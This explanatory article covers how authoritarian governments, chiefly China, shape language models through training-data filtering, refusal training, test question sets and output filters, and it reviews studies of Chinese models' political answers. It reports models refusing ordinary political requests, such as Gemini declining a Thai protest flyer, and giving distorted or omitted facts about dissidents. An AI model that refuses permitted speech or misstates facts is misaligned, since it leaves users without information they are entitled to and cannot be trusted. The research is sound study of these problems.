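# AI Systems Aligned to the Values of Authoritarian Governments

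## What does it mean to align an AI system to a government's values?

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to requests. Alignment means shaping a model to behave according to chosen intentions or values. A company usually chooses these, but some governments also require or press developers to make models express, favour or avoid certain political or moral content. China has binding rules of this kind, and Russia now has a law of its own.

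The issue is clearest in two harder cases. Suppose the government of Iran or North Korea shaped a model to its own preferences. Should anyone elsewhere accept that model, and would the government have had the right to shape it that way?

For both countries the question is still largely hypothetical. Iran's plans trace to a 2021 directive from Ali Khamenei, then Supreme Leader, according to *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), an analysis by the security company Recorded Future. An official Iranian page, CISTC's *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*, gives March 2026 as the date for the final release of a national AI platform and promises a large open-source Persian language model. That date fell during the war that began in February 2026 and during a nationwide internet shutdown of about 88 days, described in *Seismic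 Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), from the rights organisation Freedom House. Iran's investment in AI is also small. Filterwatch's *Control Over Innovation* (2025) reports that the country's communications minister put it at less than $50 million, against about $20 billion in Saudi Arabia.

North Korea is further from having such a system. NK Insider's *North Korea isn't building the next ChatGPT. It's building something else* describes a government that treats AI as a tool of national development and has no plans for a consumer chatbot. The Korea Times (2025) reported, though, that researchers at Kim Il Sung University study how ChatGPT works in order to adapt such technology for domestic use. In The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025), the director of the university's AI institute concedes that UN sanctions obstruct cooperation abroad.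 Neither country is known to have a model that people abroad use, so most of the evidence comes from China.

### Methods that do not supply the values

Alignment is commonly described as making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that this description does not specify what or whose values are the target. Ball and Hackemann (2026) draw out the political consequence in *Position*, where they call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools". The same training that stops a model from giving instructions for a bomb can stop it from describing a historical event or a political opinion. In this technical sense, a model that faithfully served the North Korean government would be well aligned to that government.

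Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the problem into a technical part, how to encode values in a system reliably, and a normative part, which values to encode. Gabriel doubts that the two parts are fully separable, and so questions the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical part first and load whatever values they like afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This suits moral theories that maximise some quantity, such as happiness, better than it suits rights, which rule out certain acts whatever the total. If so, the technical methods slightly favour some values before anyone has chosen which to encode. This is unlikely to hinder a censor, since compliance with a rule such as "decline these topics" is easy to score.

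Even if a model infers its values from what people do and say, someone must still decide whose words and actions count. Gabriel adds that people's beliefs do not settle what is right, because people can be mistaken. Where a government controls speech, a model that learned from public opinion would partly learn which views the censors allowed.

Some uses of these methods are still less acceptable than others. Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest the decision. This test is itself a value judgement, and its best defence is that nearly every state has formally committed itself to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

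### One request, three places where values enter

For the study *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, researchers asked ten commercial models in March 2026 to write protest flyers criticising a government or its leader. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer criticising the King of Thailand and cited lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to royalty, although the request came from Australia. The values behind this refusal could have entered the system at any of three points.

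In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a large body of text. Developers filter that text beforehand, with lists of words and web domains or with a second model that classifies each document. If they removed reports of Thai protests and arguments about the monarchy, the model would have little to put on the flyer. Ball and Hackemann note that a model cannot produce information left out of pretraining unless later training or the user's request supplies it.

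Post-training is later training that teaches the model how to respond, including what to refuse. In a widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which of several answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. In another method, developers write a set of principles, and the model critiques and revises its answers using those principles. If the raters mark down protest flyers, or the principles forbid mocking a monarch, the model learns to decline such requests, although it still has the knowledge to fulfil them.

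Some direct evidence suggests that the underlying material survives post-training. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, before and after post-training. The internal structure that distinguishes partisan positions was still there afterwards, but post-training had cut the link between that structure and the model's output, so the answers looked neutral. The study covers only one model and one kind of political content, but the result fits Ball and Hackemann's view that post-training changes are shallower than pretraining changes and can be undone by further training or a carefully worded prompt.

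The last place is the running service, where developers commonly put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text and may add filters that check the request or the answer. Financial Times journalists, cited by Ball and Hackemann, saw the Chinese model Yi-large generate an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. A protest flyer could appear and then vanish in the same way.

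Ball and Hackemann rate the three places by what it takes to intervene there and by how deep the change goes:

| | Pretraining data | Post-training | Instructions and filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | the pretraining pipeline | the model's parameters | the running service |
| Computing power | very high | moderate to high | negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | high | moderate to high | low to moderate |
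| Ease of change | moderate to difficult | moderate | easy |
| Depth of change | fundamental | persistent | superficial |

These differences matter for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the "weights") so that others can run and retrain them. People who download such a model don't get the service's filters, but they do get what pretraining and post-training put in, and can try to train some of it away. A state that could never afford pretraining might likewise add its own post-training to a published model, which is probably the cheapest way for the Iranian or North Korean case to become real. Published models are good enough to make this worthwhile. In a newsletter, the Human Rights Foundation (HRF) describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that performed nearly as well as the top models of OpenAI and Anthropic. HRF also notes that North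 Korea apparently cannot acquire advanced chips, which would hamper retraining too, though far less than training from scratch.

It is hard to tell from the outside why a model refused a request. The Oversight Board's researchers ruled out the cloud providers' additional filters by switching them off, but still could not tell whether refusals came from biases in the training data, the effects of post-training or deliberate restrictions. The models' own explanations did not help, because some cited a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping but then produced the requested flyer when the target was Donald Trump or King Charles III.

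### Three routes of state influence

Most governments lack the means to develop leading models, so their main way to shape an AI system's values is to order private developers to do it. China's rules do this by requiring generated content to conform to "socialist core values". Such an order can cover all three places where values enter a system. Foreign companies may also comply if they want access to the market badly enough.

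A government can instead build a model, or have one built. Iran's national platform is one example, although Filterwatch names several private firms behind it, including Damatech, which is developing a language model for industry. Other states speak of "sovereign AI", meaning systems under national control. Just Security gives the example of Vietnam, where the technology firm FPT announced a $400 million investment in AI infrastructure in 2025 and the state launched a national data fund. It is sensible to want a model that knows Vietnamese culture, but the same article raises the concern that governments will use local culture to justify censorship.

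The remaining route requires no contact with developers, because governments shape the public text that all developers draw on. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) describes how censors delete posts, citizens keep quiet out of fear, and paid accounts repeat official positions. China blocks Wikipedia, and its government-backed alternative, Baidu Baike, has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in Chinese Wikipedia. A developer anywhere who wants encyclopedic text in Chinese will therefore find mostly government-approved text. This influence acts only through training data, and it may be accidental, since censorship began long before chatbots existed. A model can pick up the censors' preferences without its developer having chosen those values.

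Because a model can be influenced in several ways, its country of origin is weak evidence of its values. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States. Models from authoritarian countries did not give more authoritarian answers than the others, and the ones that stood out were Grok 4.1 (American), EuroLLM (European) and GigaChat (Russian). However, all the prompts were in English. The benchmark also measures agreement with authoritarian attitudes in general, not loyalty to one government's positions, so a model could score low and still refuse to discuss Taiwan.

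### Which governments are authoritarian

An authoritarian government is one that does not answer to its people through free elections and independent courts. Studies usually take their classifications from Freedom House or V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy). Freedom House rates countries as free, partly free or not free. V-Dem sorts them into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. It draws on about 4,200 scholars and other experts, who assess more than 600 attributes of each country, according to UTS's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026).

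China, Iran and North Korea are clearly authoritarian. In Iran, where it is dangerous to make a protest flyer, authorities killed thousands of protesters in January 2026 and imprisoned around 50,000 people, some of whom, Vesteinsson writes, had only posted on social media.

Other governments are harder to classify as democratic or authoritarian. V-Dem's 2026 figures put 74 percent of the world's population in autocracies, and Democracy Without Borders notes that these include India and Indonesia, both of which hold competitive elections. Reclassifying India alone would move more than a billion people from one category to the other. V-Dem allows for measurement error, and the chart that Democracy Without Borders reproduced from the previous year's report marks "grey zone" countries just above or below the line. The components of democracy also don't always change together. The V-Dem Institute's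 *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) puts American democracy back at its 1965 level, mainly because checks on the presidency have weakened, while the electoral components have held steady. A developer who resolved to refuse the demands of authoritarian governments would find it easy to decide how to treat Iran's government but difficult to decide how to treat India's.

### Legitimacy and pluralism

Whether a government has the right to shape a model is a question of legitimacy, which has two senses. Normative legitimacy is the right to exercise power. A government has descriptive legitimacy when the people under its power believe it has that right. A popular tyrant may have only descriptive legitimacy, and a fairly elected government may have only normative legitimacy if half the country thinks its election was fraudulent.

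*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses legitimacy in the descriptive sense and distinguishes it from alignment. Alignment concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives, while legitimacy concerns what gives someone the right to set them. Abiri's example is social media, where platforms gave far more people the means to speak, but the public still questioned why a handful of firms should govern speech. Similarly, a state's model could be useful without the public accepting the state's right to set its objectives, though that acceptance is hard to measure where people risk prison for criticising the government. Theories of legitimacy differ on whether a government's normative right comes from elections, consent or good results.

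Pluralism also has two senses. It can mean the fact that people hold different values, or the ideal that institutions should make room for those differences. The various kinds of pluralistic alignment are attempts to design models that meet this ideal. Current models do this poorly. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) reviews evidence that their output mostly reflects Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that post-training narrows the range further.

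The Lowy Institute's *United States, China or Russia* reports that authoritarian governments argue their societies should not have to accept the Western values embedded in AI systems. The complaint has a real basis, but people within a country also hold different values. Iranians disagree with one another and with their rulers, so the fact that Iranian values differ from American ones does not by itself show that the Iranian government is entitled to decide which values a Persian-language model expresses.

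### Using, endorsing and justifying

"Should anyone accept that model?" can mean several things, one of which is whether people will use it. A programmer in Nairobi may pick a Chinese open-weight model because it is cheap and writes good code, and never ask it about politics. Download counts and market shares measure this kind of acceptance.

To endorse the model, the programmer would also have to know what it refuses and whose preferences it follows, and still be content with it. Surveys and experiments can test for this, provided that people have the relevant facts and can answer without fear.

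Justification is different again, because it depends on reasons. Gabriel aims to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, so endorsement under good conditions may well be one of those reasons. But it cannot be the only one if, as Gabriel also holds, people can be mistaken about what is right. A government could win the endorsement of every user of its model and still have had no right to silence the citizens who wanted the flyer.

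## What do authoritarian governments require of AI models, and how do developers comply?

China is the easiest country to study, because its regulators publish their requirements in unusual detail, down to the number of questions a developer should use to test a model. Russia's law is newer, and its practical effect is harder to judge. Iran and North Korea have AI plans and research, but little is known about any rules they set for models.

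### The legal duty in China

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English in AGORA's archive of AI laws, are China's basic rules for generative AI. Seven government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them in July 2023, effective that August. Article 4 requires providers and users of generative AI to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites people to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity or social stability. The banned content also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information, several of which democracies also restrict in some form.

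The core socialist values are twelve terms that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. Nobody could train a model on such a list directly, and the measures don't require developers to prove that their models promote harmony or freedom. Developers can instead test whether forbidden content appears, but some of the forbidden categories are very broad. For example, an accurate answer about a famine or a massacre might break the rule against harming the nation's image.

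Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of whatever its service generates. A chatbot company in China therefore cannot use a search engine's defence that somebody else wrote the content. Article 14 requires a company that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the fault through further training or similar means, and report it to the authorities. Inspectors can also require the company to explain where its training data came from and how it labelled the data. The measures refer to other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, for penalties. Where those laws specify no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

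These requirements apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The measures don't cover a university or company that develops a model without offering it to that public. As Article 2 is worded, they also don't cover a service that a Chinese company runs only for users abroad. If a foreign service reaches people in China and breaks the rules, Article 20 directs the CAC to have other agencies take "technical measures" against it. A developer could therefore train one version for China and another for everyone else. Ball and Hackemann point out that training separate versions for each region is expensive and complicated, which may lead developers to apply the strictest country's rules to all their users.

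### Filing with the regulator

In China, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before the public can use a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI rules, lists the same test under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which predate general chatbots and cover news feeds and short-video apps. A general chatbot will discuss almost anything a user brings up, so it almost certainly fits the description.

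The Chinese procedure, *bei'an*, differs little from licensing in practice, although its name means putting something on record, because the provider has to pass an assessment first. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) classes it under "authorisation, registration and licensing" and gives a total of 796 filed services at the end of February 2026. By 31 October the total had reached 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly filed services. This 56 percent rise in eight months shows that the procedure has not stopped companies from launching models in large numbers.

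Applications that only call a model already on file go through a simpler registration with a local office of the regulator. By the end of October, 955 had registered, nearly twice as many as in February. Each must display the name and number of the model it uses. The regulator can therefore concentrate on the underlying models, since any restriction trained into a model passes to the applications built on it.

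Foreign companies also file. A headline accompanying Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple's AI service, Apple Intelligence, completed its filing for tablets and laptops in November 2026.

### The national standard

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, contains the details of how to assess a model, which the interim measures leave out. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" in the number means that the standard is recommended, so companies are formally free to ignore it. But according to its introduction, one of its purposes is to support filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would have to persuade the regulator in some other way that its model was safe.

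Developers helped to write it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI, whose Yi-large model gave the critical answer about Xi Jinping that vanished from the screen. They worked with universities, China's national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The developers' involvement may explain why the requirements include sample sizes and pass marks that engineers can use.

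The standard defines safety by listing 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of core socialist values, and they closely follow Article 4 of the interim measures. Only three of these are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism or social instability. The others include terrorism, pornography, and a catch-all for anything else the law prohibits. Of the remaining risks, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical advice.

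The list names no events, people or topics, so a developer cannot learn from it whether its model may discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The developer has to work out from experience, and from whatever officials tell it privately, which subjects count as harming the national image.

### Filtering the training text

The developer first chooses sources, which can be web domains, data suppliers or published datasets. Before collecting text from a source, the developer checks a random sample of it. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning that it involves any of the first 29 risks, the developer must exclude the source. The developer repeats the check after collecting the text.

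Excluding whole sources can remove a lot of harmless text. Suppose 6 percent of a human rights organisation's pages criticise the Chinese government and the rest cover other countries. If the developer counts the criticism as harm to the national image, it excludes the whole site, including the pages about other countries. If only 1 percent of a general newspaper's articles contained such criticism, the developer would keep the newspaper and remove only those articles in the next step. Copyright and privacy violations count towards the same 5 percent limit, so a source can also be excluded for reasons unrelated to politics.

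The developer then filters all the remaining text with keywords, classification models (programs that sort text into categories) or human checks. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks under core socialist values and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums account for 2,500 entries, and the developer decides how to distribute the other 7,500. An assessor checks at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent of them should be clean. A second, automated check covers at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98 percent.

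Developers may use foreign text but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, and the standard sets no ratio. Text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan counts as foreign for this purpose. The interim measures also require developers to improve the truth, objectivity and diversity of their data, which is hard to reconcile with removing one side of a political dispute.

A companion standard deals only with training data. CSET translated the draft as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* and notes in its introduction that the document's idea of safety covers both preventing physical harm and censoring text that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. The government issued the final version in April 2025.

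The state also supplies its own text. Ball and Hackemann describe a "mainstream values corpus" that the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, developed to show developers what party leaders consider safe. The authorities had blocked Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models and datasets, in 2023. Developers have a reason to use an official corpus even if they aren't ordered to, because text selected by the party's newspaper is unlikely to fail an inspection.

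### Teaching the model what to refuse

Filtering misses some material, and a model can combine harmless text into an unwelcome answer, so developers also use post-training. Under the standard, they should treat the safety of the model's output as one of the main measures of its quality. Suggested methods include collecting questions that provoke risky answers, training the model to handle them better, and testing it again.

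Annotators label or write the examples for this training. They must be trained themselves and pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws as well as the annotation rules. For examples that teach a model to do ordinary tasks, the standard requires only a manual check of a sample from each batch, but a second person must approve every example that teaches it to be safe.

These methods can promote official views as well as suppress others. In May 2024, according to Ball and Hackemann, the CAC revealed plans for a chatbot guided partly by the 14 points of Xi Jinping's political philosophy. But most of the published tests for ordinary commercial models concern what a model must avoid.

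### The test questions

The developer prepares three sets of questions. One tests whether the model's answers are safe across all 31 risks, another contains questions the model should refuse, and the last contains questions it should answer. The sets must cover every language the service operates in, so a model that was careful in Chinese but candid in English would not meet the standard.

The question sets in the standard are much smaller than those in press reports. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 report that the CAC required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that models should refuse.

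| | Minimum in the standard | Size reported in 2024 | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions testing safe answers | 2,000 | 20,000 to 70,000 | at least 90% of answers safe |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 5,000 to 10,000 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | none given | at most 5% refused |

The reported figures are thus 10 to 35 times the minimum for the general test and 10 to 20 times the minimum for refusals. The two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict. The report predates the standard, so the regulator may have asked for more in its early reviews. A company might also prepare far more questions than the minimum to be safe. But the larger figures are not the current written requirement. The minimum sizes and the refusal percentages come from an appendix of reference methods, and the 90 percent rule is in the main text.

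Ball and Hackemann report that about half of the prompts that models were expected to refuse concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The standard requires at least 20 questions on each risk, so only 60 of 500 questions must cover the three plainly political risks. If their report is accurate, developers were concentrating on politics far more than the written minimum requires.

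The standard calls for a set of questions that a model must answer, covering China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, with at least 20 questions on each. An assessor puts at least 300 of them to the model and fails it if it declines more than 15. A developer therefore can't comply by making its chatbot decline everything about Chinese politics and history. The chatbot's answers must also avoid harming the national image, and an obvious way to meet both requirements is to give the official account.

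Specialised models are the exception. If a medical chatbot does not need to discuss Chinese history, its developer may remove the subject from the questions the chatbot must answer, but must then add it to the questions it must refuse.

At the minimum sizes, only 400 of the 2,000 questions have to concern core socialist values. A model could give unsafe answers to half of those, answer everything else safely, and still reach the 90 percent pass mark. A developer would be unwise to rely on this margin, because the legal prohibition has none.

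The standard applies this test to the model's own output, before any filter alters it, so a company can't pass by putting a strict filter on an unrestrained model. If the company also publishes the parameters of the model it prepared for filing in China, anyone who downloads them also gets the restrictions that helped the model pass.

### Filters and reports after launch

Once the service is running, the provider uses keywords and classification models to check what users type. It must warn users that it will take measures such as suspending the service if they enter illegal or unhealthy material repeatedly, or too often in one day. It must also employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service.

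Article 11 of the interim measures requires providers to keep users' input confidential, but Article 14 requires them to keep records of users who use the service for illegal activities and to report them to the authorities. Someone who asks for help with a protest flyer may therefore risk being reported as well as refused.

Models that run on a phone or laptop are harder to supervise because they can work offline. For such models, the standard requires a security module on the device that checks output against a keyword list and keeps logs. The list must update regularly when the device is online, and the logs must be available for upload or export. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that three of the 133 services newly filed in September and October 2026 ran on phones.

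Ball and Hackemann's comparison shows that filters are far easier to change than pretraining, so the controls work at different speeds. Developers should update the keyword list at least once a week and the question sets at least once a month. If a scandal broke, they could block its name within days and test the model on it within weeks, but they could leave it out of the training text only when they built the next model.

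CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly. It cites the rules on personal information and copyright as examples of detail added in the final version. The rules on political content may be easier to enforce, because a developer has more to fear from a political scandal than from an unlicensed book in its training data.

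### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The interim measures still govern the filing system, and the CAC's November 2026 notice cites them as its basis. China has so far added rules for particular kinds of service instead of replacing the measures with a general AI law. However, Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), the law firm's July bulletin, lists a call from the state planning agency to speed up work on such a law.

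The newest rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality, such as AI companions. Guo (2026) reports in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* that they ban content that harms the nation's security, honour or interests, incites subversion or promotes separatism. They also bar these services from encouraging suicide, drawing secrets out of users, and flattering users or making them emotionally dependent in ways that damage their real relationships. Many people in democracies would welcome these protections for users, but companies must comply with the political prohibitions in the same document too.

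The government also runs enforcement campaigns. People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse, removes 5.6 million pieces of unlawful* (2026) reports that by early September one campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign's stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to children. The figures do not show how much of the removed material was political, and "false information" can include true statements the government denies.

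### Russia's law

The State Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, passed a law on AI on 8 July 2026. It uses the categories of sovereign and national models and refers to traditional Russian spiritual and moral values. Sovereignty concerns who controls a model, while the wording on values concerns what the model expresses, so a model developed entirely in Russia could still give answers that the government dislikes.

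A presidential decree of November 2022 lists the traditional values, which include patriotism, service to the fatherland, the strong family, historical memory and the unity of Russia's peoples, but also human rights, mercy and justice. Like China's twelve terms, they are too general for a developer to know which answers are acceptable. For example, the government could cite service to the fatherland to forbid criticism of the war in Ukraine, even though a critic could cite mercy in making it.

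A reference to these values is only a statement of principle unless someone has a duty to comply, compliance can be checked, and failure carries a penalty. China built all three around its own values clause. The 2023 measures made providers responsible and subject to suspension, the filing system gave officials a point at which to intervene, and the 2025 standard set the size, coverage and pass marks of the tests that developers prepare. In Russia, the signs to look for are a comparable test in the government decrees that implement the law, or a power to keep a model off the market because of its values.

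Russian developers may follow official values even if the wording that sets them out has no legal force of its own. Other Russian laws already punish certain statements, such as "discrediting" the armed forces, and a company that depends on state contracts has good reason not to release a chatbot that makes such statements.

### Iran, North Korea and other states

Ball and Hackemann, drawing on Freedom House, list Iran, Vietnam, Thailand, Russia and Belarus as places with reported state intervention in AI models or attempts to build models that follow the government's political agenda. This is weaker evidence than the Chinese documents because it does not establish what any of these governments requires of developers.

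Iran's best-known effort is the national platform that was due for release during the 2026 war. A government that pays for its own model has less need for published rules because it can instruct the developers directly. This applies even more to North Korea, where the known researchers work at a state university and there is no public chatbot to regulate. Outsiders would have to question such a model to learn its values, since they would not have official documents like those China provides.

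The Chinese standard gives some idea of how much work a small state would face if it adapted a published model. It requires at least 3,000 questions and 10,000 keywords, which a few dozen officials could write within weeks. Retraining the model and running it for millions of people would cost far more. Sanctions and chip shortages therefore mainly hinder Iran and North Korea from building and operating a model, and would do little to stop either government from deciding what the model should refuse.

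### The dual-use argument

Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods are dual-use, meaning that they serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Their example of another dual-use technology is nuclear physics, which produced both power stations and the atomic bomb. The same alignment methods can suppress bomb-making instructions or political facts, so each improvement helps both safety researchers and censors.

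The Chinese standard supports this argument because it contains no separate technique for censorship. It puts subversion, pornography, racial discrimination and breaches of privacy in one list of risks. A developer builds classifiers that cover the whole list, trains its model against the list, and reports a single pass rate. An engineer who made the classifiers better at detecting pornography would probably make them better at detecting dissent too.

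Chinese developers' models have to refuse at least 95 percent of one set of questions and no more than 5 percent of another. Meeting both limits takes precision, because a crude filter either blocks too little or annoys users by blocking too much. Developers elsewhere want the same precision, because customers dislike chatbots that decline harmless requests. Work on that commercial problem also lets censors block content with less loss of usefulness.

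Ball and Hackemann think the danger is growing because more people get information from AI. They cite a six-country survey in which weekly use of generative AI rose from 18 to 34 percent between 2024 and 2025. They also point to the small number of companies that make the leading models and to the spread of authoritarian government. States can compel the companies that have technical control of the models, so a government needs to influence only a few firms to affect a very large number of users.

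Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that governments can censor AI without alignment methods, for instance by banning foreign models, as China does. This is true, but such a ban doesn't control domestic models. China wants a competitive AI industry, so it needs a way to make its own models both useful and politically safe. Another objection is that laws and courts prevent such misuse. Ball and Hackemann accept that they offer some protection in liberal democracies, provided that the state is willing and able to enforce its laws. They offer none where the government itself demands the censorship.

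Some people would go further and stop alignment research altogether. They argue that AI companies shouldn't decide what adults may read, just as nobody expects Microsoft to inspect every document people write in Word. They see jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) as a safeguard for freedom, similar to the virtual private networks people use to get round internet censorship. Ball and Hackemann reject a halt because models without restraints can help criminals and the danger grows as AI systems act with less supervision. They prefer independent audits, competition between models and better public understanding.

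Their argument would be stronger with an estimate of how much difference alignment research makes. China had keyword lists and human censors long before it had chatbots, and it would have applied them to AI in any case. Alignment methods are also already public, so censors could keep using every current technique if the research stopped now. Better alignment does give them a model that people still want to use after the state has restricted it.

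## How do models built under these rules answer political questions?

Chinese models tend to refuse more questions about Chinese politics than American models do, and some more often leave out important facts or repeat the government's account. The size of the difference varies widely with the model, the language of the question and the kind of help the user wants. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who sent the same questions to many models and compared the responses. This method shows what the models do, but not which rule or stage of training caused it.

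### Refusals, errors and short answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions on Chinese politics to nine models. Each question took the form "tell me about" a person, event, law or organisation. The subjects came from events that censors had suppressed on Chinese social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They include the Dalai Lama, Xi Jinping, the mass detentions in Xinjiang, George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and "Tank Man", who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989.

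Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2). They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent.

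According to the supplement to Pan and Xu's study, BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests. It seldom refused on Chinese leaders, policies or historical events, including a set of historical questions that covered the Great Famine and the Cultural Revolution. The other Chinese models followed a similar order. Models probably answer questions on these subjects more often because the government has an official account of them or allows some discussion, so there is something safe to repeat, while the government mostly prefers silence about imprisoned dissidents.

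Pan and Xu also checked whether the answers were accurate. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. The rate was only about 8 percent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, so not all the Chinese models had a high rate. However, BaiChuan had fewer chances to be wrong because it refused to answer so often.

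In one inaccurate answer, a Chinese model disputed that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist, saying that no official information in China identified him as one. Another answer, to a question about internet censorship, said that the government manages the internet lawfully and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A third described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who was imprisoned for calling for political reform, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. This could be an ordinary mistake by a model that had seen little text about Liu, but censorship is a good explanation for why it had seen so little.

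The evidence on length is weaker. Pan and Xu report that the Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, even after they removed refusals. But in the supplement, ChatGLM's remaining answers averaged 447 characters, more than GPT-4's 385 or so, while GPT-4o's averaged nearly 1,000 and raised the American average. Some models are wordier than others, so comparing a model's answers to different questions is more useful. DeepSeek's answers averaged about 590 characters on less sensitive questions and about 400 on the full set, refusals excluded, so it seems to have written less on sensitive subjects.

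### What could explain the gap

Factors other than regulation could also explain these answers. The models learned from Chinese text that was already censored, their developers may have had less computing power, and their customers may have wanted different things. Pan and Xu tried to separate these explanations by examining 30 of the 145 questions, which they judged less sensitive, on subjects such as the 1911 Revolution and China's charity law. They used Baidu's censored search engine to confirm that information on these subjects was available in China. A model that was only less capable or more cautious in general should have refused these questions about as often as the rest. The Chinese models refused far fewer of them, and the gap with the American models shrank.

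They also asked the questions in English. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have answered much more freely in English. The models refused somewhat less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This is weaker evidence than the comparison by subject, because a model uses the same parameters in both languages, and an English question can still bring out what it learned from Chinese text.

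The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before China's interim measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused the least often of the four models. This is consistent with the rules having increased refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could explain its openness just as well. Pan and Xu describe their study as observational and do not claim that regulation caused the behaviour.

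The models are also old. Three of the Chinese ones date from 2023 and DeepSeek from 2025, and developers have replaced all of them several times since. The study accessed the models through APIs, which can behave differently from consumer apps. In manual tests, Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot's app end a conversation and erase it from the user's history. The study's refusal rates may therefore understate what ordinary users in China experienced.

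The results for newer models are less clear. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) with four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). It matched 58 requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as manipulating an election or suppressing opponents, with 58 non-political requests of similar harmfulness. If the Chinese models were especially guarded about politics, the gap between them and the American models should have been wider on the political requests than on the others.

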